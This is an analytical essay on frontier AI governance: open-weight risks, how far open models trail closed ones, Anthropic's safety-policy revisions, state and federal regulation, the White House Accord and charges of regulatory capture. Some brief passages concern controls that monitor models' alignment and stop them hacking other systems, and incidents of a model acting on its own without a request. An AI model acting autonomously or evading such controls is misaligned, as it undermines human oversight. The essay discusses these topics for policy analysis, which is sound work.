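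The added risk from a release depends on what people could already get. In 2025 Eric Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI tested this by retraining gpt-oss to be as dangerous as they could make it in biology and hacking. It remained weaker than o3, a closed OpenAI model, and was at most slightly better at biology than existing open models. These results were a reasonable argument for publishing gpt-oss, but the argument gets weaker if every developer uses it in turn, because many small increases in risk can add up to a large one.

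### Can safeguards survive retraining?

A developer can make retraining harder by keeping dangerous material out of the model's original training data. Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues tried this in *Deep Ignorance* (2025), training models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch after filtering out text on dangerous biology. The filtered models resisted attempts to teach them the missing knowledge with up to 300 million tokens (short pieces of text) of related material, and did more than ten times better than models with earlier safeguards added after training. The filtered models were no worse at unrelated tasks.

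But the filtered models could still use dangerous information if someone put it in the prompt or gave them a search tool. Filtering is probably also less useful against hacking, because a model needs much of the same knowledge to break software as to write and repair it. Amodei describes another approach, modular training, as promising, and wants testing to show whether such methods make a particular model safe enough to release.

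### How far behind are open models?

By late 2026, the best open models were about three or four months behind the best closed models available to the public in general ability, and about six or seven months behind at hacking.

The engineer Sebastian Raschka measures how far open models lag behind closed ones by finding the first public closed model to match each new open model's score on a fixed index. Most open models were two to six months behind when they came out, according to HeadTopics' *中国企業主導のオープンソースAI、プロプライエタリ型と性能差は？*. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind and Amazon's Ergo was 175. Kimi K3.1 Pro was still the best open model on 3 December, 93 days after a closed model had reached its score.

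Epoch AI found an average gap of four months in the first part of 2026, compared with three in October 2025. Mozilla estimated 4.4 months, based on the length of the tasks that models can complete. For hacking, Epoch AI put the gap at six to seven months in October.

General benchmarks may make open models look more capable than they are. In May Amodei said China was six to 12 months behind in the most dangerous hacking abilities. Kimi K3 posted strong scores ten weeks later, and Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) took them as a sign of how fast a lead can shrink. But the government tests showed that Kimi K3's hacking was much further behind than those scores implied. In *Import AI 465* (2026), Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, also reported some brittleness behind the scores. All these gaps are between public models, and the leading companies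 have stronger ones in-house.

### What the gap means for a slowdown

If open developers keep up their pace, closed developers can't delay the frontier by more than their lead without falling behind, however they spread out the slowdown. Suppose the closed developers are four months ahead and halve their speed. The open developers draw level after eight months, by which time the closed developers have made four months of progress instead of eight, a delay of four months. If the closed developers stop completely, the open developers draw level after four months, and the delay is again four months.

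A three- or four-month lead is too short for the six months of control work in Bostrom's example, and much too short for the one or two extra years that Amodei wants. A six- or seven-month lead in hacking would barely cover the control work, if hacking were the ability that mattered.

The leaders would probably have longer than this, because open developers partly depend on them. One way they do so is distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers. Amodei says this can bring Chinese models to within a few months of American ones but not level with them. If the leaders stopped releasing stronger models, followers would have nothing newer to copy and would have to find new methods and pay for larger training runs themselves.

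Open models can help with that too, since Clark saw early signs that Kimi K3 could do AI research. But a follower that has always been four months behind may need much longer than four months to take the lead.

### What both sides accept

Hardly anyone objects to openness about a developer's goals and who makes its decisions, or to sharing safety techniques, provided the details don't help attackers evade them. In *Clopen AI*, Krakovna (2016) suggested that developers could also share part of the technology. They could publish the code that defines an AI's goals but not the code that makes it good at achieving them, so the public could judge the goals without being able to build the system.

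The two sides also broadly agree on publishing the weights of models that can't do much harm. Amodei calls them "a public good". They disagree about which models are harmless and who decides. Microsoft and the other signatories want rigorous testing, with protections that respond to demonstrated harms, while Amodei wants mandatory tests before release for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed.

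Nobody can recall weights once a developer publishes them, so testing is most useful beforehand. Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3 as an online service on 16 July and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. UK AISI and CAISI released their first test results on 23 July. Eleven days between launch and publication is enough for a preliminary test but not for defenders to prepare. A gap of several months would give defenders time to use the model to find and fix flaws, and users would still get the weights.

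## Does building at the frontier let a company set better norms?

A developer can decide on its own to wait a few months between launching a model and publishing its weights, and others may then copy that precaution. Anthropic's founders staked their company on other developers copying its precautions in this way. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic* in March 2025, Amodei explained why he and several colleagues had left OpenAI at the end of 2020. When models cost $1,000 or $10,000 to train, they had noticed that more computing power and data made models better at all kinds of mental tasks, and they expected this to hold for training costs up to $10 billion. OpenAI's leaders broadly agreed, but Amodei's group thought those leaders weren't serious enough about building such powerful and unpredictable systems in the right way.

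Amodei calls the years since then almost a side-by-side experiment. But the two companies compete for the same staff and customers, and each changes what the other does. The race to the top depends on that influence, but it also makes the two companies harder to compare cleanly.

### How one company could pull up the rest

Amodei argued in November 2026 that a company that publishes its safety methods lets rivals use them, and that if it also publishes detailed analyses of risk, the public can oversee the industry better. A company's responsible practices also attract talented people, which gives rivals a reason to match those practices.

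Amodei's example is recruiting. Many people have joined Anthropic because of a particular responsible practice. When they accept, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down that this practice was the reason. Once a few candidates have done so, he says, the other companies almost always become much more interested in the practice.

The only evidence for this is Amodei's word, but the mechanism is plausible. However, recruiting pressure can spread cheap precautions and still do almost nothing to encourage pauses. Suppose, with invented figures, that a rival loses three researchers a year because it lacks some precaution, and would have paid $5 million to keep each one. Adopting the precaution then makes sense if it costs less than $15 million a year. A team that studies how models work internally might fit that budget, but a six-month delay to a frontier model could cost billions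 in sales.

Amodei leaves out a drawback of attracting careful researchers to Anthropic, which is that rivals then have fewer people arguing for caution. OpenAI lost a whole group of them when Anthropic's founders left.

Holden Karnofsky, who works on Anthropic's safety policy, puts more weight on making precautions cheap. In a July 2025 interview with Robert Wiblin, he argued that a competitive company can find ways to reduce risk that don't lose it the race, which makes rivals more likely to adopt them. He compared this to campaigns for cage-free eggs, where ten protesters could be enough to get a pledge from a grocer, and companies kept perhaps half of their pledges or more. The comparison only partly helps Anthropic, since the campaigners changed food companies without owning one. (Karnofsky is married to Anthropic's president and says he isn't a neutral party.)

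In 2022, Anthropic held back the first version of Claude for about six months because, Amodei says, it wasn't sure the model was safe and didn't want to start a race. The delay probably cost the company a lot of money, so it is decent evidence that Anthropic meant what it said. But it didn't lead other companies to adopt better norms, and the race started anyway when OpenAI released ChatGPT that November.

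### Who copied whom?

Safety frameworks offer a better test of whether companies copy each other, because the frameworks are public. Anthropic released its Responsible Scaling Policy on 19 September 2023, setting out in advance which safeguards each level of dangerous capability would require. If a model could help someone make biological weapons, for example, Anthropic would need stricter protection against misuse and against theft of the model's weights. By December 2025, twelve companies had frameworks of this general kind, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025).

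The idea came from outside Anthropic. Karnofsky developed it with METR, then called ARC Evals, before he joined the company. METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) appeared a week after Anthropic's policy and mentions consultations with several parties. METR wanted each developer to state which warning signs it would test for, what protections it would need, and whether it was prepared to pause if protections fell behind. It hoped more than one company would adopt such a policy within months, but warned that voluntary commitments wouldn't be enough.

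When Anthropic (2026) announced a new version of its policy, it claimed that the original had encouraged OpenAI and Google DeepMind to adopt broadly similar frameworks within a few months. The order of events is consistent with this, but governments were also pressing developers for such policies. In September 2023 the British technology secretary asked leading developers for their safety policies before a summit at Bletchley Park. The UK Government's *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies* reports that six companies, including these three, published them on 27 October. The government also recommended that developers say in advance which capabilities would lead them to slow down or pause. By then OpenAI already called the idea a "Risk-Informed Development Policy". It published a full framework in December, and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024, days before a second summit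 in Seoul.

At the Seoul summit sixteen companies promised to publish frameworks, and four more joined later. METR's first survey, in August 2024, covered three policies. METR counted twelve by March 2025 and still twelve that December. Six of those companies, including Mistral and Zhipu, had published nothing by late 2025, according to METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*.

So nine of the twelve frameworks came after companies had made a public promise to governments. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, describe all twelve as following the Seoul summit, which is true of most but gives too little credit to the companies that started earlier. Anthropic probably contributed most by turning a proposal into a working document. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, say that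 many companies modelled their frameworks on it. Government pressure better explains why most of those companies wrote a framework at all.

Commitments that would cost companies more have also spread less widely. All twelve frameworks in METR's December survey described safeguards for releasing models, but only nine gave conditions for halting a release and eight for halting development.

The case that other companies copied Anthropic is stronger for a tool it built to satisfy its own policy. In May 2025 Anthropic turned on stricter safeguards, including programs called classifiers that check users' questions and the model's answers for help with chemical or biological weapons. Karnofsky thinks Anthropic would not have made the classifiers so hard to get around without the policy, because the work needed help from busy people all over the company. Anthropic says that some other companies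 have since added similar classifiers for biological weapons. Adopting them has a downside, because they annoy customers when they block harmless requests. Still, any AI company has its own reasons to avoid a link to a biological attack, so these companies may have added classifiers without Anthropic's example.

Parts of the frameworks have also become law, in California's SB 53 and in similar rules in New York and the European Union. Anthropic says voluntary policies like its own helped to inform these rules. Laws also bind companies that wouldn't follow Anthropic's example voluntarily. But California lets each company choose its own danger thresholds, so the duty to have a framework has spread further than any particular standard. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic wrote a separate framework to comply with California's law while keeping its own policy. He worries that companies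 could give the state one document and follow another.

### What happened to the promise to pause

Anthropic's original policy implied a much more demanding commitment. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes a passage saying that the company would temporarily stop training more powerful models if its safety procedures couldn't keep up. As Williams and Freund point out, the promise always had an exception for dangerous rivals, and the exception grew over time.

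| Version | If safeguards fall behind | What rivals' behaviour changes |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Pause training | Anthropic might loosen its limits in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless actor close to causing a global catastrophe |
| October 2024 | Don't train or deploy without adequate safeguards | Anthropic might lower its safeguards if a rival passed a danger threshold, or was about to, without equivalent ones |
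| February 2026 | No general promise to pause | Anthropic will delay in two situations that depend on its rivals |

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) explains the last change as a response to a collective action problem. If one developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. Anthropic adds that this situation had not yet arisen, so it gave up the promise before having to keep it. The company also blamed "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation, according to Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses*.

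In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky (2026) defends the revision of Anthropic's policy, which he led, mainly as a correction of design flaws. Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance of reaching the next danger thresholds within two years. Karnofsky thought the company could meet the matching security standard in that time only by pausing, perhaps for years, or by restricting its models heavily enough to have a similar effect. That gave Anthropic a reason to avoid finding that a model had crossed a threshold. Two weeks before the revision, Anthropic decided that its Claude Opus 4.6 model had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, but admitted that such judgements were getting harder and more subjective. The decision may well have been correct, but outsiders have less reason to trust a close call when the other answer would be expensive for the company.

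Many people had taken the promise as binding. In the comments on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one critic recalls Anthropic employees saying it was binding more than a dozen times, and another says people made career decisions because of it. Karnofsky accepts that Anthropic was responsible for the impression, but he says a voluntary pause was never a core goal and critics have given few specifics about who promised what.

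METR's 2023 proposal had included an exception for reckless rivals too. A developer that used it was supposed to tell its employees, its board and the government that its own work was no longer safe. Under its new policy, Anthropic instead publishes reports on the risks of its models every three to six months, and it must say in them if it considers a model's risk significant. Williams and Freund doubt that a report admitting to unacceptable risk would get the same reaction as a pause. They still prefer the new policy to a promise that Anthropic would probably have broken, and they note that the company kept all its existing safeguards.

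The two remaining promises to delay apply to models that could make AI progress about twice as fast as it was between 2018 and 2024. Under the first, Anthropic will hold such a model back until it can make a strong case for safety, but only if there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a similar model. The promise lapses once Anthropic no longer has a significant lead. But competitors keep their best models in-house, and Anthropic concedes that it often won't have enough information to know whether the promise applies.

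Under the second, Anthropic will match its competitors' safety if every competitor at that level can show that it has catastrophic risk under control. If even one can't, this doesn't apply. If there were five competitors, each with an independent 80% chance of meeting the standard, all five would meet it only about a third of the time.

The old policy started with strict safeguards that Anthropic could relax if rivals were lax, while the new one starts with weaker safeguards that Anthropic will strengthen if rivals are strict or if it is clearly ahead. If every company copied the new version, they would all start out lax and could stay that way, though they could also all stay strict if they got there. Anthropic promises a serious effort to adopt any better precaution that a competitor develops, if it can do so at a similar cost. This helps spread cheap precautions, which were already the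 easiest to spread.

Anthropic clarified in April 2026 that it remains free to pause. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, asks why any other company should make a commitment that Anthropic can't. Being honest about the limits of a promise is better than pretending, but rivals have now watched the industry's leader on safety drop its most demanding promise under competitive pressure.

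### Two races at once

Mowshowitz's broader objection, in his reply to Amodei's November essay, is that Anthropic races to superintelligence so that it can also race to the top, and draws other companies into both races. He considers this a bad trade because he thinks the "top" is still far from safe enough. He also points out that, by Amodei's own account, a company can set an example from second place.

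Amodei answers that a company has less influence from behind the frontier. Nobody has measured how much less, but Anthropic's history supports Mowshowitz's view. When Anthropic published the policy that many companies later imitated, in September 2023, OpenAI's GPT-4 was ahead of anything Anthropic had. Anthropic was at or near the frontier by the time it dropped its promise to pause. A company needs a serious model to show that a precaution works in practice, but it may not need the best one.

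Karnofsky had answered a similar objection in the 2025 interview, saying that too many competitors don't want to slow down. He said they would be delighted if Anthropic did, because they would have a better chance of winning and could recruit more easily. He expected that if everyone who shared his fears stayed away from AI companies, AI would slow only slightly, and he thought the world would be worse off overall.

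That is a good argument against quitting, but Mowshowitz's point about second place doesn't require Anthropic to quit. Events have also weakened the argument's premise. Demis Hassabis said in January 2026 that he would favour a pause if everyone else paused, and other company leaders, including Amodei, called for a slower pace (though not a pause) later that year. Karnofsky's view that the race isn't a coordination problem is also hard to reconcile with the policy he led, which gives a collective action problem as the reason for its main change. Anthropic's promise to match careful competitors will hardly ever apply if most rivals don't want to slow down, and if they do, its decision to keep racing probably affects them more than he acknowledges.

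New companies founded for safety reasons have also made the field more crowded. OpenAI's founders feared that a single company would control AI, Anthropic's founders lost confidence in OpenAI, and Musk, an OpenAI co-founder, later started xAI. In the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, when all the teams can see one another's capabilities, going from two teams to three shrinks the leader's average lead by a quarter. Enmity between the teams would have to fall by about a quarter to offset this. The added danger comes from newcomers that reach the frontier, which is where a race to the top is supposed to work best. However, the model leaves out the benefit Anthropic claims, which is that one company can raise another's standards.

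### Telling a higher standard from a faster race

Both effects can be real, so their relative size matters. Suppose Anthropic's presence brings dangerous AI forward by six months, the risk of catastrophe starts at 20%, and a year of safety work removes a tenth of that risk. The six lost months of safety work would have lowered the risk by about one percentage point. Ignoring any benefits of getting AI sooner, Anthropic would leave the world safer only if its own care and its influence on others lowered the risk by more than that. It would have to lower the risk considerably more if the lost months came just before AGI, when safety research may be most productive.

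It would be good evidence that Anthropic raised standards if a rival adopted a burdensome precaution soon after Anthropic did, without a government asking for it, and kept it when competition got harder. It would be evidence that Anthropic sped up the race if rivals released models earlier or cut tests in response to its models. The frameworks mostly don't count as evidence of higher standards, because governments asked for them. The classifiers come closer. When competition got harder, Anthropic itself abandoned its promise to pause. Amodei concedes that being ahead accelerates the field, but neither he nor his critics estimate by how much.

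Anthropic's 2026 revision creates a natural experiment. In December 2025, eight companies' frameworks, including Anthropic's, had conditions for halting development. If the other seven companies keep their conditions, the norm no longer depends on the company that helped to start it. If they drop them and point to Anthropic, as Williams and Freund feared some might, that would confirm that Anthropic has influence, though its influence would have weakened the norm.

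The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gives mixed evidence on whether a frontier company can improve norms. Anthropic came first overall and in five of six areas, but OpenAI beat it on risk assessment because it ran a broader set of tests and worked more with outside testers. A race to the top should produce that kind of overtaking, and Anthropic may now have to respond under its promise to match better precautions. Meta rose from sixth place to fourth, partly because xAI fell from fourth to seventh. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral all got failing grades. These companies could see Anthropic's example too, so a good example seems to have little effect on a company whose staff, customers and government don't penalize it for ignoring one.

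## Should rules be written before the evidence is in?

Governments can penalise a company that ignores a good example, but first they have to decide when they know enough to write the rule.

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described what is now called the Collingridge dilemma in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). When a technology is new, a government can steer it cheaply but doesn't know where the harm will come from. By the time the harm is clear, jobs, investments and habits depend on the technology, so steering it is slow and expensive. Collingridge mentions an early twentieth-century British royal commission on the motor car, which thought the worst problem was dust from untarred roads.

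Collingridge recommended decisions that people can easily correct when they turn out to be wrong, because he didn't expect better forecasts to solve the problem. An early mistake in a law matters much less if somebody can fix it in six months. The law could include an expiry date, or a threshold that an agency can change without going back to the legislature.

### Early or late?

The first argument for writing rules early is that lawmaking is slow. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares it to Treebeard, Tolkien's talking tree, who takes a full day to say hello. If the computing power used to train frontier models keeps growing fivefold a year, it will grow 125-fold in the three years a law might take to pass. Meanwhile, the companies the law would restrain get richer and hire more lobbyists.

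The case for waiting is that legislators who act early may regulate the wrong thing. Amodei says it was clear in 2023 and 2024 that AI might one day escape human control or help someone make biological weapons, but it was not clear what form the danger would take or how to test for it. A law written then could have created a lot of paperwork and missed the main risks.

Wrong rules can also stay in place for years. Suppose a law covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, and better algorithms cut the calculations needed for a given capability by a factor of 3.5 each year. Two years later, a developer could build an equally capable model with about 8 × 10²⁴ calculations, and the law wouldn't cover it.

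Early on, the few people who understand a technology mostly work for the companies that make it, so those companies have a lot of influence over the first rules. Waiting doesn't reliably reduce that influence, because the companies gain money and allies in the meantime. Delay improves the rules only if people outside the industry use the time to learn more about the technology.

Anthropic argued for starting with transparency laws, which would make developers reveal their tests and incidents so that legislators could write targeted rules later. Amodei now thinks the evidence has arrived, mainly because of what Mythos could do to computer security. That evidence came with fairly little harm, but waiting for evidence works only if the first clear evidence is something people can survive.

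### Europe started early

The European Commission proposed its AI Act in April 2021, nineteen months before ChatGPT's release. The draft sorted AI by use. It banned a few uses, placed strict duties on "high-risk" ones such as screening job applicants, and left most others alone. It had no specific rules for a general model that one company trains and thousands of others use for different purposes.

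Legislators added those rules in 2023, over objections from the French, German and Italian governments, which preferred self-regulation. The final Act came into force in August 2024. It presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations poses a systemic risk, and the Commission can change that number without a new law.

The duties for general models took effect on schedule in August 2025. Most of the high-risk rules, the older part of the Act, were due to apply from August 2026, but the technical standards explaining how to comply weren't ready. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing those rules to December 2027 for most uses and August 2028 for AI inside regulated products such as medical devices.

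The draft missed the most important development in the field, which fits the case for waiting. But Europe was able to add rules for general models within about a year of ChatGPT partly because it already had a bill to add them to. It isn't clear how much of the postponement was good sense and how much was lobbying, since the standards were late but executives of more than 40 European companies had also asked for a two-year delay.

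### What California gained by waiting

California's legislature passed SB 1047 in August 2024. The bill covered models that took more than 10²⁶ calculations and $100 million to train. Their developers would have needed a safety plan, a way to shut the model down and, from 2026, a yearly outside audit. The bill would have banned them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as mass casualties, and the state could have sued them for violations.

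Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, California's AI safety bill, on 29 September 2024. He objected mainly that a model's size is a poor guide to its danger, because a small specialised model could be as harmful as a large one. He asked a group of experts for advice, and they recommended more transparency. Exactly a year after the veto, he signed SB 53, which relies mostly on disclosure.

After a year of study, SB 53 kept the threshold of 10²⁶ calculations, the feature that Newsom had criticised most. The worst incidents since then have involved very large models anyway. But the law required less of companies, because it dropped the yearly audits and the ban on unreasonably dangerous releases. In 2026 Amodei asked Congress for something close to both.

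SB 1047, the vetoed bill, may also have had a better reporting rule for the Hugging Face breach. Under SB 53, losing control of a model counts as a critical incident only if someone is hurt. SB 1047 would have required a report within 72 hours of any incident that demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm, including one in which a model acted on its own without a user's request. OpenAI's lawyers could have disputed whether the breach increased that risk, but they could not have argued that it was exempt because nobody was injured.

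Still, a weaker law does more than a stronger bill that never becomes law. California's delay did more to build agreement than to add knowledge. Google, Meta and OpenAI had all opposed SB 1047. New York and Illinois have since passed transparency laws too, with Anthropic's support.

### Take the deal or hold out?

Safety advocates faced a similar choice in Washington in October 2025. The AI industry and Senator Ted Cruz wanted federal preemption, a national law that overrides state ones. Anton Leicht, a policy writer, and Dean Ball, a former Trump White House official, urged advocates to accept broad preemption quickly in return for federal rules on frontier AI. *A deal not worth making*, published in Transformer, gives their reasons and the objections of Transformer's editor, Shakeel Hashim.

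Leicht expected AI to become a bigger political issue, with child safety and jobs crowding out worries about frontier models. The industry had also set up super PACs, which can spend without limit on campaigns, to defeat candidates who favoured strict rules. On this view, the advocates' position would only get weaker.

Hashim thought the threat from the super PACs was exaggerated. They were copying Fairshake, a cryptocurrency group, and there was little evidence that Fairshake had swung elections. Hashim also doubted that the deal could pass. A ban on state AI laws hadn't won even 50 votes in the Senate, a new attempt would probably need 60, and every exception that attracted Democrats would lose Republicans. Advocates who abandoned their allies on child safety and jobs would have none in the next fight. Hashim preferred a smaller trade, in which federal rules on frontier safety would override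 state laws on that subject alone.

The November 2026 midterm elections mostly matched Hashim's forecast. Democrats won both houses of Congress. *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (Transformer, November 2026) argued that the industry's campaign groups did poorly, pro-safety groups did well, and strong AI legislation had become much more likely. Transformer is Hashim's own publication, so its assessment isn't independent, but the election result isn't in doubt.

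Leicht was right about the other issues. Candidates of both parties campaigned on job losses, electricity bills and children's use of chatbots, as the law firm WilmerHale described in *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (November 2026). So far these issues seem to have brought frontier safety more attention, though they may still compete with it when Congress chooses what to pass. Hashim was also lucky, because AI doesn't seem to have decided many races, so the new majority has little to do with the strategy of holding out. Any bill also still needs President Trump's signature.

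Holding out also left the country without a federal law in the meantime. In an invented example, the quick deal gives 40% of the protection of an ideal law from the end of 2025, while holding out gives a 60% chance of 80% protection starting two years later. Over *T* years, the deal is worth 0.4*T* and holding out is worth 0.48(*T* − 2), so holding out is better only if *T* is more than 12. If the election raised the chance of the later law to 90%, the threshold would fall to four and a half years. If the quick deal also had only a 50% chance of passing, the threshold would fall to a little under three.

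People who expect dangerous AI within a few years therefore had the strongest reason to take a mediocre deal, provided it was really on offer. Hashim's most important claim was that it wasn't. The failed Senate votes support this, although nobody tested the exact bargain that Leicht and Ball proposed. (Ball kept pressing for federal action. In May 2026 he and Ben Buchanan, a former adviser to President Biden, called on Congress to mandate independent audits, according to The Dossier's *The Federal AI Moat*.)

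### Government by request

Without a statute, the administration improvised, and White House staff spent months on an executive order that would have put new models through an extended government review. In May 2026 David Sacks, a venture capitalist and Trump's former AI czar, persuaded the president to scrap it in what the chief of staff described as a last-minute call. Hindustan Times' *Inside the White House Tussle to Sway Trump on AI* reports that Trump later signed a slimmed-down version after the chief of staff and the Treasury secretary pressed for it.

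The June order called for a "voluntary framework" giving the government access to top models up to 30 days before release, and said it created no licensing requirement. Later that month, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. In October, Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* concluded that companies now faced licensing in practice. In early November, the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

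This is roughly what *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026) calls regulatory debt. It builds up when a government stretches laws written for other purposes to cover a new technology, much as programmers pile quick fixes on bad code, and each new fix takes more work than the last.

Officials can act faster without written rules, but outsiders then can't check whether they had good reasons. The Commerce Department took two models out of use and let them back within three weeks, which Congress could never do. Reason's *The Age of Stupid—and Self-Serving—AI Regulation Is Here!* (2026) recounts that the Pentagon had already labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after a contract dispute. The withdrawal might have been a sensible precaution, a mistake or the result of a grudge. Published criteria would let outsiders tell which, and companies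 would also know what to fix before a release.

### The White House Accord

Trump and the heads or senior executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's new term for AI.) Gold (2026), in *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump’s AI industry pledge*, and NDTV's *How State Dinner Chat Led To Big Tech's New AI Pact* (2026) trace the idea to Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, who discussed AI rules with the Speaker of the House at a state dinner. He circulated a draft, and Nvidia's Jensen Huang gathered support. Stan (2026), in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*, adds that Huang and administration officials helped shape the text. Leaders from Microsoft and Amazon came to the lunch but didn't sign.

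Each company promises four layers of control, which Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes at length:

- internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and stop it from hacking other systems;
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work;
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator who checks the same thing;
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

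The first layer improves on rules that apply only at launch because it covers training, including that of models a company never releases. But the auditor judges whether the controls operate as intended, so a company with weak controls could pass if they work as designed. The results go to the board and don't have to be published. Business Standard points out that there is also no common auditor or testing method.

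The Accord has no penalties. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves, according to Infosecurity Magazine, but the signatories accept that it may make sense to turn the steps into law one day. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, welcomed the Accord as a path to self-regulation that left open other questions about governing frontier AI.

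It originally had no timetable. On 3 December officials and the companies agreed some dates, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The companies are to form the internal team and hire the auditor by 31 December, and to have minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027. Their board committees will also aim to meet by 31 January.

The Accord seems to be partly a substitute for stronger regulation. Hindustan Times reported that Zuckerberg, Huang and Elon Musk had recently stalled a plan for an industry-funded regulator. All three then signed the Accord, which includes a call for audits but gives no regulator any power. A voluntary pledge can prepare the way for a law, as company safety frameworks did in California, but it can also give politicians a reason not to pass one.

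### Amodei's five principles

In the November essay, Amodei outlined federal legislation with five elements, which UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) summarises.

1. **Risk assessment.** Companies would assess risks before training a model and before using it internally, as well as before release, and publicly report serious incidents.
2. **Testing and auditing.** A government agency or licensed private bodies would test models, and a regulator could block a release that was too dangerous.
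3. **Embedded evaluators.** Outside experts would work inside each company with the access of an employee, as bank supervisors do.
4. **Speed limits on recursive self-improvement.** For about 60 to 90 days, a company could not use a significantly more powerful new model to improve later ones. An agency could extend the period, and there would be narrow exceptions for safety work.
5. **Pacing the frontier.** The law could cap the computing power that companies spend on raising capabilities, or forbid them to train or deploy models beyond a certain capability without adequate safeguards. Amodei prefers the second and would let an agency set the thresholds.

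Federal rules would be a minimum, so states could go further, and complying with them wouldn't protect a company from being sued.

The outline handles the Collingridge dilemma better than a detailed statute would. Congress would decide now who has authority over which dangers, and an agency would set the specific numbers as evidence arrived. But an agency with flexible powers can loosen rules as easily as tighten them.

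Licensed private regulators have a similar weakness. In *Regulatory Markets*, Hadfield and Anthropic co-founder Clark argue that legislatures struggle to turn laws into technical requirements quickly, and that leaving standards to industry is undemocratic. They propose that governments make companies buy oversight from private regulators that the government licenses. Companies will tend to prefer lenient regulators, so the scheme works only if the government is willing to revoke regulators' licences.

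| | Outside checks | Power to stop a release | Binding? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | Yearly audit | Courts, if the state sued | Yes |
| SB 53 | Company discloses how far it used them | None | Yes |
| The Accord | Auditor hired by the company | None | No |
| Amodei's outline | Government or licensed testers, and embedded evaluators | A regulator | Yes |

### The charge of regulatory capture

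Regulatory capture happens when rules come to serve the firms they regulate. In October 2025, Sacks accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". When Amodei called for pacing AI development in September 2026, Sacks described the call as another attempt at regulatory capture.

The usual mechanism is a fixed cost. If an audit costs $5 million, it adds 0.5% to the cost of a $1 billion training run and 50% to that of a $10 million one. Zuckerberg acknowledged to Congress in 2018 that a large company has the resources to follow extra rules and that a smaller one just starting out might find it harder. Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026) adds that METR, the evaluator Amodei named as an example, has ties to the same donors as Anthropic. The Dossier raises the question of who else could staff an expert body, since many specialists work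 for AI companies or depend on their money.

A rule can serve private interests even when some of its supporters are sincere. In a story economists tell, Baptists and bootleggers both supported bans on Sunday alcohol sales, the Baptists for moral reasons and the bootleggers because the bans removed their competition. R Street applies the story to AI, where honest safety advocates and profit-seeking firms could together produce rules that suit the firms.

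The fixed-cost argument is weaker against existing rules and those Amodei has proposed. SB 53's main duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in revenue, and Amodei's mandatory tests would apply only above a threshold of computing power that a start-up with seven engineers wouldn't reach. Townhall considers Meta the competitor most at risk, but also notes that Meta made over $60 billion in profit last year. Meta can therefore afford an audit, though rules against releasing open weights could hurt it much more.

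A better objection is that speed limits would favor Anthropic, because if every company has to slow down equally, the companies in front stay in front. But the limits would also hurt Anthropic more than a company that uses AI less in its research, so their net effect isn't obvious.

Capture can also produce rules that are too weak. Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, interviewed 17 experts, who worried mainly that industry influence would lead to no regulation, weak regulation, or regulation that favoured some goals over others. By that standard, the Accord deserves at least as much suspicion as Anthropic's proposals, since one of the regulated companies drafted it. Carney (2026), in *It's not 'regulatory capture' by the AI giants*, had argued a week earlier that big business doesn't need to capture rules it created. Sacks also has interests of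 his own, since his firm holds stakes in SpaceX and many AI start-ups. Some administration officials privately looked into whether he could profit from blocking regulation.

The economist Alex Tabarrok doubts the charge against Anthropic for a different reason. According to UA.News, he says that real capture happens over years and mostly in private, whereas people are debating AI rules in public and are largely wary of the industry. Townhall's own example, the Civil Aeronautics Board, fits this description. The board, which regulated American airlines, approved no new major carrier in 40 years, and few voters were paying attention.

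Tabarrok's reply works best when a law is being passed. Anthropic had been lobbying Congress in private for a bill that leaked in October 2026, and the publicity forced one of the company's top lobbyists to promise revisions, including to the part on whether federal rules would override state ones. But the public will pay much less attention in 2030, when an agency revises its testing thresholds or renews an auditor's licence. The unpublished federal framework already lacks the openness that Tabarrok relies on.

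### How to tell safety from advantage

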